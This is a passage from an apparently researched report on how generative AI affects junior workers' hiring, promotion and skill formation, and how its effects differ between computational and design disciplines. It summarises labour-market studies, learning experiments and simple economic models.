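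This comparison counts a firm as an adopter from the start, even if it posted its first AI vacancy in 2025. Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore also tracked junior employment before and after each firm's first AI vacancy. It held steady in the two years before the vacancy, began to fall about two quarters after it and was 8% lower after eight quarters. They also tested the interest-rate explanation and found that when rates changed unexpectedly between 2015 and 2021, future adopters did not cut junior jobs more than other firms.

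#### Fewer hires, fewer departures

As in the payroll data, the fall came from reduced hiring. Relative to other firms, adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter and had 1.1 fewer leave.

Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the drop of four junior hires a quarter at firms that adopted AI as a fall of about 80%, because the average firm had hired 5.1 juniors a quarter beforehand. That average seems to cover all firms, most of them small. Adopters are about five times as large as other firms. They made about 30 hires a quarter across all ranks, and roughly half of the hires at a typical adopter were junior. Four fewer juniors out of about 15 is a fall of closer to 25%.

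The fall began in early 2023, surprisingly soon after ChatGPT's release. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may have cut hiring for work they expected AI to take over, because leaving a post unfilled is easier than dismissing someone later. They could not test this, but if they are right and firms expected too much of AI, some of the junior jobs could come back. The fall was largest for graduates of middle-ranking universities and smaller for those from the most and least prestigious ones.

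#### Contrary evidence from Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official employment records and found that AI adoption had no effect on earnings or hours, a finding Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge. The Danish estimates rule out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch, which is good evidence against a general collapse in work. They are weaker evidence about the balance between senior and junior staff, because a workplace's total hours can stay the same while seniors replace juniors. Denmark's central bank found that among adopters only the smaller firms shrank, which fits poorly with an American result that comes mainly from large firms.

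Executives also report that AI has had little effect on employment so far. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* summarises a survey of nearly 6,000 senior managers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of their businesses had adopted AI. Like the Danish records, their answers cover total employment, which can hide opposite changes for juniors and seniors.

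#### A smaller share without fewer juniors

The broadest study, *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026), reports the least alarming results for juniors. It analysed 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries, comparing foreign affiliates of companies that had adopted AI with similar affiliates of companies that had not. This comparison is useful because a parent company's decision to adopt AI is less likely to reflect the job market where its foreign affiliate recruits.

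Juniors' share of the workforce fell at the adopters' affiliates, but mainly because senior employment grew. If an office with 50 juniors and 50 seniors hires five more seniors, the junior share drops from 50% to about 48%, even though the number of junior jobs hasn't changed. This is much better for graduates looking for work than the American result, but the balance between ranks shifts similarly in both cases, so a leader who tracks only the junior share could not tell them apart.

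### How juniors can gain on tasks and lose jobs

Experiments hold a person's tasks fixed, but firms can change who does what. Hosseini and Lichtinger use this difference to explain how AI can help juniors most on each task and still reduce demand for them. In their model, juniors do a firm's simpler tasks and seniors do the harder ones. AI reduces junior work by taking over the simplest tasks completely. Each junior also gets more done on the remaining tasks, so the firm may need fewer of them. But juniors with AI can also take over some tasks that seniors used to do, which creates junior work.

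The second of these effects can go either way. For a task that juniors still do, the model gives

new junior labour ÷ old junior labour = ρ × (1 + δ)^(σ − 1)

where δ is the juniors' productivity gain and σ measures how easily the firm can use more of one task in place of another. The factor ρ is at most 1, and it falls as AI makes production cheaper. The model holds the firm's total output fixed.

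This example uses a gain of 25% (δ = 0.25) and sets ρ to 1 for simplicity. σ is low when tasks must come in nearly fixed proportions, as when every sales report needs one set of queries and one write-up. At σ = 0.5 the ratio is 1.25^(−0.5), or 0.89, so the firm needs 11% less junior labour. At σ = 1 it needs the same amount. At σ = 2 it needs 25% more, because it shifts towards the work that juniors now do cheaply.

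To see which of these effects occurs in practice, Hosseini and Lichtinger matched job advertisements from 1,000 firms to a standard list of tasks. At firms that adopted AI, tasks that AI can do became less common in junior advertisements after ChatGPT's release. The most exposed tasks declined by 15–17 percentage points more than the least exposed ones, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Senior advertisements showed no such change. Typical senior tasks did not start to appear in junior advertisements either, so juniors seem to have lost lower-level work without gaining any senior work.

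The model leaves out growth. A firm that becomes more productive may sell more and need more people of every rank. Chandar and Klein Teeselink include this in their own model, which splits the change in demand for workers into a productivity effect across the whole firm and a change in the tasks left for each type of worker. Suppose growth raises a firm's need for all staff by 5%, but AI takes over tasks worth 6% of junior labour. Senior employment then rises by 5%, while junior employment falls by about 1%. Chandar and Klein Teeselink's estimates suggest modest productivity gains, and senior jobs shifted towards occupations exposed to AI while junior jobs appeared to shift away from them.

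Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, found that firms adopting earlier kinds of AI needed fewer people in exposed occupations, but that their higher productivity created enough demand elsewhere to keep the overall effect on employment modest. When AI affected only a few of a job's tasks, workers could shift their effort to the others. For example, a junior analyst whose queries an AI agent now writes could spend that time with the sales manager, if allowed to.

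### Agents and the newest hiring data

Most of the data on adopters end in early 2025, before agents became common. On OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to more than 400 AI models, agents' share of the text processed rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) uses these figures to study 34.8 million US job postings by listed companies.

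The researchers had no direct record of which companies used agents, so they inferred exposure from share prices. If a company's shares tend to move more than others' in weeks when agent use grows quickly, investors presumably expect agents to matter to it. Companies with higher exposure later mentioned AI agents slightly more often in their official filings. One standard deviation more exposure raised the probability of a mention by 1.4 percentage points.

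Borri and colleagues then fixed each company's exposure score just before September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0. Exposure had no clear relation to job postings before the release. Over the next six months, postings grew 4.7% less for each additional standard deviation of exposure. The reduction in growth was 4.5% for non-senior jobs and 4.9% for jobs that required less than six years' experience, but it was not statistically significant for senior jobs. Advertised wages did not drop.

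The results extend the earlier pattern into the period of AI agents, with the same difference by rank, but they rest on a long chain of inference. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, share prices respond to many things, and a job posting does not always lead to a hire. Companies that investors expected to change for other reasons may also have posted fewer jobs.

#### Anthropic's own staff

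At Anthropic, which relies heavily on agents, juniors have fallen from 27% to 9% of technical hires and from 21% to 14% of technical staff since early 2025, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the company's October report. Junior vacancies have fallen particularly sharply since December 2025. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*.

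The company tripled in size over roughly the same time, so the smaller share of juniors doesn't necessarily mean fewer juniors. If its technical staff also tripled, every 100 technical employees became 300, and the number of juniors among them doubled from 21 to 42 even though their share fell by a third. A company that made the same change in its hiring without growing would have lost juniors.

Wilmers and colleagues report that Anthropic's hiring managers now put less weight on technical expertise and more on autonomy and judgement. That could also count against beginners, who have had less chance to demonstrate either.

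Outside researchers questioned the report's motives and framing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article. Anthropic was expected to go public soon, and a company that sells agents benefits from the impression that they can replace staff. A fast-growing company also has reasons unrelated to AI to prefer experienced recruits, such as a shortage of people with time to train beginners. The managers' answers are better evidence about AI than the hiring figures are, because the managers gave AI as their reason.

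### Promotion and career progress

The best available figure on promotions for juniors already inside a firm comes from Hosseini and Lichtinger. Before 2023, 0.82% of juniors were promoted to a senior level in an average quarter. At firms that adopted AI, the rate then rose by 0.033 percentage points relative to other firms, or about one extra promotion a quarter for every 3,000 juniors.

Even this small rise in the promotion rate may not mean that anyone's prospects improved. The rate is the number of promotions divided by the number of juniors, and firms that adopted AI had hired fewer juniors. New recruits are rarely promoted, so hiring fewer of them can raise the rate without any extra promotions. If a firm has 96 juniors instead of 100 because it hired fewer, the same number of promotions raises the rate from 0.82% to 0.85%, which is enough to explain the whole increase. The figures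 are evidence against a large slowdown in promotion up to early 2025. They provide little evidence about the effects of the AI agents that followed, or about whether a promotion still brings the same pay and responsibility.

Workers' own accounts are a little more favourable. In Dixon's August 2026 survey, about 9% reported a promotion related to AI and about 3% a job loss. These answers reflect what people believe about their careers, and an employee who learned to use AI and was then promoted may credit the tool for a decision the manager made on other grounds.

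In Denmark, AI users moved into better-paid occupations where the tools are more relevant. Too few did so to raise average earnings.

#### Scientists who used AI

The clearest example of AI users advancing faster comes from science. Hao and co-authors reported in *Nature* that junior scientists who used AI in their research became established in 7.33 years on average, compared with 8.70 years for those who did not. But the data go back decades before ChatGPT, so much of the AI was specialised machine learning that took a lot of skill to use. Using an assistant that anyone can open in a browser distinguishes a person far less.

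#### Open-source programmers

In *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) asked whether AI had changed who succeeds among programmers who publish open-source software. Lasting differences between programmers should shrink if AI lets weaker ones catch up, and grow if it multiplies the output of those already ahead.

They measured a project's success by how many other software packages came to depend on it, and then compared projects by the same person. A lasting personal advantage keeps even distant projects similar in success, while a lucky run makes only neighbouring projects similar. They describe this with

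r(k) = A + Bρ^k

where r(k) is the correlation between the success of two projects k places apart in a person's career. The term Bρ^k fades as k grows, because ρ in this formula is a rate of decay below 1. A remains however far apart the projects are, and it measures the lasting advantage. That advantage may reflect skill, but also reputation or a good position in the community.

Lasting advantage mattered slightly more after ChatGPT's release, but its importance had grown by about as much in an earlier group of programmers as they got older. After Ibrahim and Zaki subtracted this effect of age, the change was +0.03, with a plausible range from −0.22 to +0.23. The study therefore found no change, but the range is wide enough to include a considerable one in either direction. The data also end in September 2025. Employers read these public records as a kind of CV, but writing popular software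 doesn't necessarily lead to a better job.

### Why early adopters may have advanced anyway

Jones found that employees who use AI tend to have had better jobs to begin with. Early adopters may also be more ambitious, or have a manager who gives them interesting work and time to experiment. A young scientist who used machine learning ten years ago probably belonged to a group with money, computers and colleagues who knew how to do it. All of these advantages help a career directly.

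Comparing promotion rates between early AI users and their colleagues can be misleading, because stronger employees may take up AI first. Suppose a studio has 20 junior designers. Ten are standouts with a 60% chance of promotion within three years, and ten are average with a 20% chance. AI doesn't change either group's chances. If eight standouts and two average designers take up AI early, the expected promotion rate is 52% for early users and 28% for the others.

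| | Standouts | Average designers | Expected promotions | Promotion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early AI users | 8 | 2 | 5.2 | 52% |
| Others | 2 | 8 | 2.8 | 28% |

The AI users are promoted almost twice as often, even though the tool did not improve their chances. A manager who responded to this gap by training everyone to use AI would see no extra promotions.

Career progress can also lead to AI use, rather than result from it. Firms may give new tools first to people they already intend to promote, or put them on an AI project because it is important.

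Some early users of AI probably benefited in a way that later users cannot. The first junior on a team who can direct agents well becomes the person colleagues and managers ask for help, which gets them noticed and gives managers a reason to promote them. Once all ten juniors on a team can do it, the skill no longer distinguishes any of them, and a firm with two senior posts to fill still promotes two people. Everyone's output may rise while the average wait for promotion stays the same.

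Reduced hiring could help or hurt the promotion prospects of the juniors whom firms still hire. Each has fewer rivals for a senior post. But firms create many senior posts to direct juniors, and a team that replaces its recruits with AI agents may decide that it needs fewer senior people.

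## What junior staff learn when AI does the practice work

Junior staff who produce more with AI may still learn less. In most short experiments, people who let AI do a task did worse afterwards without it, while those who asked it for hints or explanations often did about as well as people who had no AI. In a few experiments, using AI improved people's later work without it. Few studies follow people for months, and in the best of them AI seems to have sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

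### How routine work trains judgement

Suppose the junior data analyst at the retailer has no AI. The sales manager asks what share of customers came back after a promotion, and the analyst writes a query that returns 140%. After an hour, the analyst finds that some customers appear in the records twice. A senior colleague reads the corrected figure and points out that the query also counts refunds as purchases. Six months later, the analyst gets a plausible 38% on another project and checks for duplicates and refunds anyway. The analyst developed this judgement by doing work the firm was already paying for.

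Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, connect this kind of training to older research on learning. Lave and Wenger described apprenticeships in which newcomers start with low-stakes tasks and gradually take on more important ones. Kapur found that learners who first try and fail to solve an unfamiliar problem understand it better than those who are taught first. Bjork calls such obstacles "desirable difficulties" because they slow people down at first but help them remember and apply what they learn.

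The senior engineers Yu and Moon interviewed in South Korea learned this way without anyone planning it. One began as a part-time developer who wrote code as told, debugged every day and tested whatever came back. Another said seniors are people who know how work should not be done, which is hard to learn from finished answers.

### Where AI removes practice and where it adds feedback

AI can take away the practice at each step of the analyst's training, or it can support it.

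| Step | AI removes the practice | AI supports the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | It writes the query from one sentence | It explains an unfamiliar command so that the analyst can begin |
| Error | The first version runs, so the analyst never sees a fault | It hints at where the fault lies |
| Correction | It repairs the query and the analyst pastes in the result | It comments on the analyst's own draft within seconds |
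| Judgement | The analyst has seen few wrong answers | The analyst has time to examine more cases |

Feedback may do little unless the learner has to work with it. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), trainee therapists completed 171 practice sessions, and the researchers randomly assigned the type of review after each one. Trainees rated a session's learning value 1.29 points higher on a seven-point scale when they received AI feedback and reflected on particular things they had said. AI feedback with only a general reflection on the session added almost nothing to the ratings. The ratings cover 91 sessions and measure how much trainees felt they had learned, which may differ from what they could do.

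### Experiments in which skill suffered

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the concepts behind Trio. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to InfoQ (2026), a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

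The gap was widest on the debugging questions, probably because the AI group had less to debug. The median participant ran into one error with AI and three without it. Some of these errors come only from misunderstanding how Trio runs several jobs at once, so fixing them teaches the concept.

More than half of the experiment's participants had at least seven years' coding experience, although InfoQ describes them as mostly junior, and the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people of any seniority are new to a tool, though juniors are new to more things at once.

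Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| Use of AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
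| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI check and fix the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The first three groups did about as well as people without AI, or better. Participants who typed out the AI's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it, so the benefit seems to come from thinking about the code. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those curious enough to ask follow-up questions might have scored well anyway.

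*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger trials with 1,222 people in the United States. Some participants practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar, which then disappeared without warning. All participants were given three more problems to solve alone and could skip any of them without penalty.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved: AI group / others | Skipped: AI group / others | Difference in solving, in standard deviations |
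|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 0.45 |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 0.42 |

The second trial gives the more reliable estimate for fractions. In the first, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few practice problems, but weak participants could avoid exclusion by copying the AI's answers. The second trial screened participants with a test before anyone had AI. The gap in solving was 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first trial, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

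In that trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. People who had the AI but ignored it solved 89%. They cannot have learned anything from the AI, so the comparison partly reflects who chose each approach, even though the groups had similar scores at the start.

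Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after sessions of about 15 minutes, when some may have been annoyed at losing the AI's help. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, also tested people two days later. They analysed results from 55 computing students who wrote short programs with either ChatGPT or a web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the programs and the web search group 69%. On a recall test straight afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the web search group 53%, and two days later the scores were 39% and 52%. The ChatGPT users did not forget significantly faster, so they had probably taken in less to begin with. Some questions were about details of the students' own solutions, which are harder to remember for someone who wrote less of the code.

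Good work done with AI can therefore give a misleading impression of a junior's skill. In a board-game experiment, *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who played better with AI tended to play worse alone, with a correlation of −0.31. The exception was a group who often explained their own reasoning to the AI and later played better alone than people who had never had AI help. Company data on AI use would not reveal such differences, because they mostly show people using skills they already have (*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, 2026).

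### Experiments in which AI taught people something

AI can also act as a tutor that answers the same question repeatedly and adapts each explanation to the person asking. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) tested ordinary chatbots with 211 undergraduates. The students had 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some could use AI, and everyone then took a test without it.

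Students with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher on a five-question test, or about one extra correct answer for every three students. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and they also wrote clearer and more relevant essays without AI. The later gains were larger among students who had asked AI to explain concepts. Those who had asked it to draft text handed in better essays at first, but that advantage was gone a week later. Students with stronger academic records tended to gain more, so AI could widen the gap in knowledge between students even as it helps them learn.

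In a trial at the University of Minnesota, about 100 law students completed a series of legal tasks. According to Midwest Frontier AI, one group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start and the other used it only for final editing. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, said in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that the early users did better on a later task that neither group could use AI for, which surprised the researchers. The early users may have benefited from starting that task with a better summary of the law. When both groups finally revised their work with AI, weak memos improved but strong ones got worse.

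The design of a tutor also matters. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a trial by Bastani and co-authors in high-school mathematics. Ordinary ChatGPT raised practice grades by 48% but lowered grades on exams without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints raised practice grades without harming exam grades, but this is a weaker result than the lasting gain among the undergraduates. Results also do not always carry over from one place to another. In *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (2026), AI-generated teaching material improved beginners' immediate performance at one university but had no overall effect at another.

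The opposite results for Trio and gene editing make sense if learning depends on which work the AI takes over. The undergraduates spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching, and their test covered what they had read. The programmers' AI removed the errors, and their quiz covered debugging. Handing over the queries could free time for the retail analyst to learn the business, but it removes the practice needed to learn to spot a bad query.

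### Months of use at work

The trial closest to a junior's real job covered 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms. Autor and co-authors randomly gave some of them access to AI for three months, according to the newsletter The Signal. After 90 days, lawyers using AI produced work that was 0.38 standard deviations better in quality, and juniors gained most. On a task without AI, lawyers who had used it still scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on average than those who had not, but this advantage came from the seniors, who were 0.45 ahead.

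Yao reports that juniors showed no average gain on that task, and that their scores were more often either good or poor than those of juniors who had not had AI. Autor and co-authors infer that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. AI thus narrowed the gap between juniors and seniors while they used it, but widened the gap in what they could do alone. An average for all juniors would have hidden both those who were learning faster and those who were falling behind.

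The evidence from the support staff whom Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied is more encouraging. When their AI assistant stopped working, those who had used it still handled chats faster than before they had it, according to Yao. They seem to have learned some of its methods, although their extra time in the job may also have helped.

Yao's own study covers a much longer period, 2018 to 2025, and 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Yao could not see who used AI, so looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, users with stronger signs of AI use improved slightly less. A difference of one standard deviation in these signs was associated with gaining about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain. There was no clear link between the signs and improvement among people who had qualified for elite contests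 that ban AI. Yao suggests that qualifying screens out people who have AI do their practice for them, but not those who use it to help them practise. But the signs could have other causes, and elite programmers are unlike most new employees.

Practising professionals may lose skills too. After hospitals introduced AI for colonoscopies, the share of procedures without AI in which doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also cites an experiment in which AI helped people while they used it but did not change their later skill.

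### From "how do I do this" to "is this correct"

Two interview studies from July 2026 suggest how AI changes what juniors learn from seniors. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026) reports on interviews with 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil. In 12 of the interviews, juniors had largely stopped asking seniors how to write something, because AI answered those questions. They instead asked seniors whether finished work followed the company's rules, or how to design a system.

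Juniors who take basic questions to AI first can have better conversations with senior colleagues. One intern began arriving with a precise account of what had gone wrong instead of just saying that the code did not work. But seniors also learn from basic questions what a junior has not understood. If AI answers those questions, the senior may see a working program and assume that the junior could explain it. Bastos and Ribeiro suggest that mentors may have to ask about the basics themselves.

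Most of the interviewees thought they learned less deeply with AI. Several had made their own rules, such as never using a function they did not understand, and these were unrelated to how long they had been in the job. Nearly all said that AI creates dependence, but nearly all denied being dependent themselves.

Yu and Moon interviewed six senior engineers and eight "juniors", but the juniors were students or recent graduates who had not started work, so only the seniors could describe what was happening in companies. A start-up founder had let many juniors go and noticed no effect on productivity. But a senior at a large company said that juniors there still did and learned much the same things as before, with AI added. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training may protect juniors' work in large firms, but they have only one such case.

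One student got the same grade in two similar courses. In the course where AI could do the assignments, the student felt they had mainly become better at using GPT. They had first tried to work without AI, but gave up when everyone else was getting nearly perfect scores. An ambitious junior employee could face the same pressure in an office where colleagues finish work twice as fast.

Interviews like these can show that a change happens and how people experience it, but not how common it is. A finding that holds for 12 of 13 people recruited mainly through personal contacts cannot be generalized to 92% of juniors. The Brazilian interviewees had all been in the job for about two years or less, so they could not compare it with the same job before ChatGPT. Even a single exception, like the senior at the large company, shows that juniors do not have to lose their routine work when seniors adopt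 AI.

### Harder work sooner, and skills that may no longer matter

Losing routine work could also help juniors if they reach interesting problems earlier. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI had made possible, and 36.9% described work that had previously been beyond their reach. A junior who no longer spends a year on small fixes might spend it making design decisions and learning from them.

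That depends on somebody noticing when the decisions are wrong. One of the Brazilian juniors was doing harder work when they let AI write a business rule for a financial project without understanding the rule. The feedback came from the client, who found the error, and the team had to reverse transactions.

A more radical argument is that juniors no longer need some of the skills they are failing to learn. Shen and Tamkin partly agree. They left code-writing questions out of their quiz because AI can easily correct mistakes in syntax, the grammar of a programming language. But the skills that suffered in their experiment were finding faults and understanding code, which people need to supervise AI. One of the Korean seniors similarly said that generating code has become easy but verifying it takes a lot of work.

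If AI becomes reliable enough, checking its work will matter less too. Yao replies that expertise still matters where the tool is weakest or unavailable. Another Korean senior was optimistic about children who grow up building things with AI, but described today's juniors as caught "in-between". None of these experiments tested whether someone can learn to judge code well by reviewing an agent's work for years while writing little of their own.

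## Why computational and design disciplines are affected differently

Most experiments on AI at work have involved programmers, and the results are a poor guide to design. Programmers can give an agent a whole task and let automatic tests catch many of its mistakes, while designers usually have to look at the result themselves. A client may also reject the work simply because AI made it. Many product designers use AI every week, but many illustrators refuse to use it. In both disciplines, the effect on pay and jobs depends partly on whether AI takes over the easy tasks or the hard ones.

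### How the work differs

#### Automatic tests

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add discount codes to an online shop. The team already has tests that check that a 10% code reduces a 50-dollar basket to 45 dollars and that an expired code changes nothing. The agent runs the tests, finds that expired codes still work and fixes the fault before anybody reviews its work. A designer at the same shop asks an agent for a checkout page that nervous first-time buyers will trust. Software can check that the text is large enough to read but cannot reliably check whether buyers will trust the page, so the designer has to judge each version or try it on customers.

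A person may have to check a design even when everyone knows what it should look like. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) asked people to edit an app's screens until they matched a picture. A moderator compared each result with the picture before stopping the clock.

But tests cover only part of software quality. Testing whether code will be easy to change next year is almost as hard as testing whether a page looks trustworthy. Stewart and colleagues cite research by He and co-authors in which programmers using the coding tool Cursor worked faster at first, but their code got worse, which later slowed them down.

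#### What the tool can see

A coding agent can open a project's files, read its error messages and find every place that uses a function. Much of what a graphic designer needs to know isn't in a file. A client may hate green because a competitor uses it, and the designer may know this only from a remark over lunch.

For *Context Collapse*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professionals who often use AI and watched them work with it. They found that the makers of AI tools treat "context" as data that accompanies a request, such as documents and earlier chats, while for professionals it means a particular client, project and set of working relationships. Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help, because information from different projects can get mixed up or go out of date. For example, a tool that remembers everything might carry a luxury hotel's style into a poster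 for a children's museum.

Moss and colleagues list software and semiconductor design among the fields they sampled, but their participant table includes nobody from either. It does include a graphic artist, a graphic designer, an animator, an accountant and several people in medicine. The interviews therefore support the claim that AI tools miss things designers know, but not that programmers have less of this problem.

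Design tools are also gaining access to more information. Figma Make, which creates and edits designs from written instructions, can use a company's design system, its shared collection of standard buttons, colours and layouts. This helps it follow the house style, but not individual clients' preferences.

#### The cost of a mistake

Mistakes in both disciplines range from minor to serious. A bug in an internal dashboard or a wrong shade on a website takes minutes to fix, but a bug in an insulin pump can kill someone, and an architect's error in a staircase is very expensive to correct once the concrete has set. Leaders can therefore judge this risk better by the task than by the discipline.

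Some programmers use agents even though they work on software where mistakes could be serious. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who already used agents and found that 32% worked on safety-critical systems and 38% on systems in live use. These figures describe the developers' projects rather than the tasks they give agents, so some may give agents only the safer tasks.

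Design students seem to use AI most at the stage when mistakes do little harm. *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students* (Broadbent, 2026) surveyed students at the Politecnico di Milano in autumn 2025. About 69% had used AI to search for articles and case studies and 68% to generate ideas, but only 12% had used it for rapid prototyping and 6% to test a prototype. A poor suggestion in a brainstorm wastes only a few seconds. Fear of errors was also the most common strong deterrent, with 71% saying it discouraged them a lot or a great deal.

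#### Originality and authorship

AI models tend to favour whatever is common in their training data, as Moss and colleagues note. This is useful to a developer who needs to sort a list, because they should normally use a standard method, and a reviewer may object to an original one. It is a weakness when an illustrator designs a book cover, because a standard cover gives the publisher little reason to hire them again, and one that looks too much like another artist's could lead to a legal dispute.

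Designers can use the same AI and still feel that the work is theirs. In Milan, 31% of students agreed that they had felt less ownership of their projects since they started using AI, while 44% disagreed. About 86% edited the AI's output always or most of the time. Broadbent suggests that students deliberately keep for themselves the stages they consider creative.

#### Acceptance by clients and peers

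People who commission illustrations often ask whether a person drew them, while people who buy accounting software rarely ask whether a person wrote the code. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026), one scientific illustrator reported that art directors immediately blacklist anyone they catch using AI. Another illustrator's publishing clients forbade it, but advertising clients were less strict. Some artists now record themselves at work to prove that they made the picture. A tool that halves drawing time has no commercial value to these artists if the client rejects the result.

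Acceptance also depends on the industry. GDC (2026), which runs a large annual conference for game developers, surveyed more than 2,300 people who work in games. Overall, 52% thought generative AI was bad for the industry, up from 18% two years earlier. Programmers were nearly as likely to hold this view (59%) as artists (about 64%) and game designers and writers (63%).

How people use the tools differs more. GDC's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026) found that 47% of those who used AI at work used it for help with code, and only 19% used it to generate assets such as images. One game designer kept their AI use secret for fear of a backlash, so such surveys may miss some AI use.

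### Easy tasks, hard tasks and the value of expertise

A job's exposure does not show which of its tasks AI could do. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that jobs with equal exposure can change in opposite ways. Their model assumes that a person who can do a hard task can also do the easier ones, but not the reverse, and that everyone in an occupation must do all the tasks that machines don't. The tasks left for people therefore determine how much expertise the job demands, how many people can do it and how much they can earn.

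Suppose a product designer resizes layouts (difficulty 2), draws new screens (5) and decides what users need (8). The average difficulty is 5. If AI takes over the resizing, the average rises to 6.5, so fewer people qualify and pay tends to rise. If AI takes over deciding what users need, the average falls to 3.5, so more people qualify and pay tends to fall.

Autor and Thompson illustrate the argument with two groups of US clerks who lost routine work to computers. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problems that require training to solve. Inventory clerks lost some of their more expert work, such as checking records and computing prices, and kept the counting and stocking.

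| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measured expertise from the language of job descriptions, treating rare, field-specific words as signs of specialised work. They acknowledge that the accounting clerks' case could have another explanation, since computers may have made bookkeeping so productive that firms needed fewer people to do it.

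#### What the argument predicts for juniors

The same agent could remove a junior's hardest task and a senior's easiest one. Writing correct code is the most skilled part of the job for many junior developers, but routine code is the easy part for a senior developer who decides how a whole system fits together. In graphic design, producing clean layouts may be a junior's main skill but a minor task for a creative director. By this argument, the junior job would become easier to enter and worse paid, while the senior job would become more exclusive and better paid.

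So far, payroll data do not fit that prediction for junior workers. In occupations exposed to AI, employment of young workers has fallen and their base pay has hardly changed. One possible reason is that AI removes tasks as well as the need for expertise. Autor and Thompson found that occupations tended to shrink when they lost tasks, which could outweigh the effect of easier entry. The people who take advantage of easier entry may also have other job titles, as when a product manager starts making prototypes.

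Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey studied hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), advertisements fell by an average of 6.1% in occupations with many tasks exposed to AI. Pay rose where AI could do the less skilled parts of a job and fell where it could do the more specialised parts. The university gives junior software engineers as an example of the second group.

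Other accounts of the same research are more cautious. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) calls the rise in pay slight. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, report only that pay did not rise where AI lowered the expertise required. There is therefore better evidence that pay rises slightly when easy tasks disappear than that it falls when hard tasks do.

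#### When AI makes a hard task easier

AI can lower the expertise a job requires without taking over any of its tasks, as when it guides a beginner through one. Hosseini and Lichtinger add this possibility to the argument and describe a race. AI makes workers more productive, which raises pay, but it also lets more people do the job, which reduces it. In a standard model of this kind, the percentage change in pay is roughly

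((ε − 1) × g − s) ÷ ε

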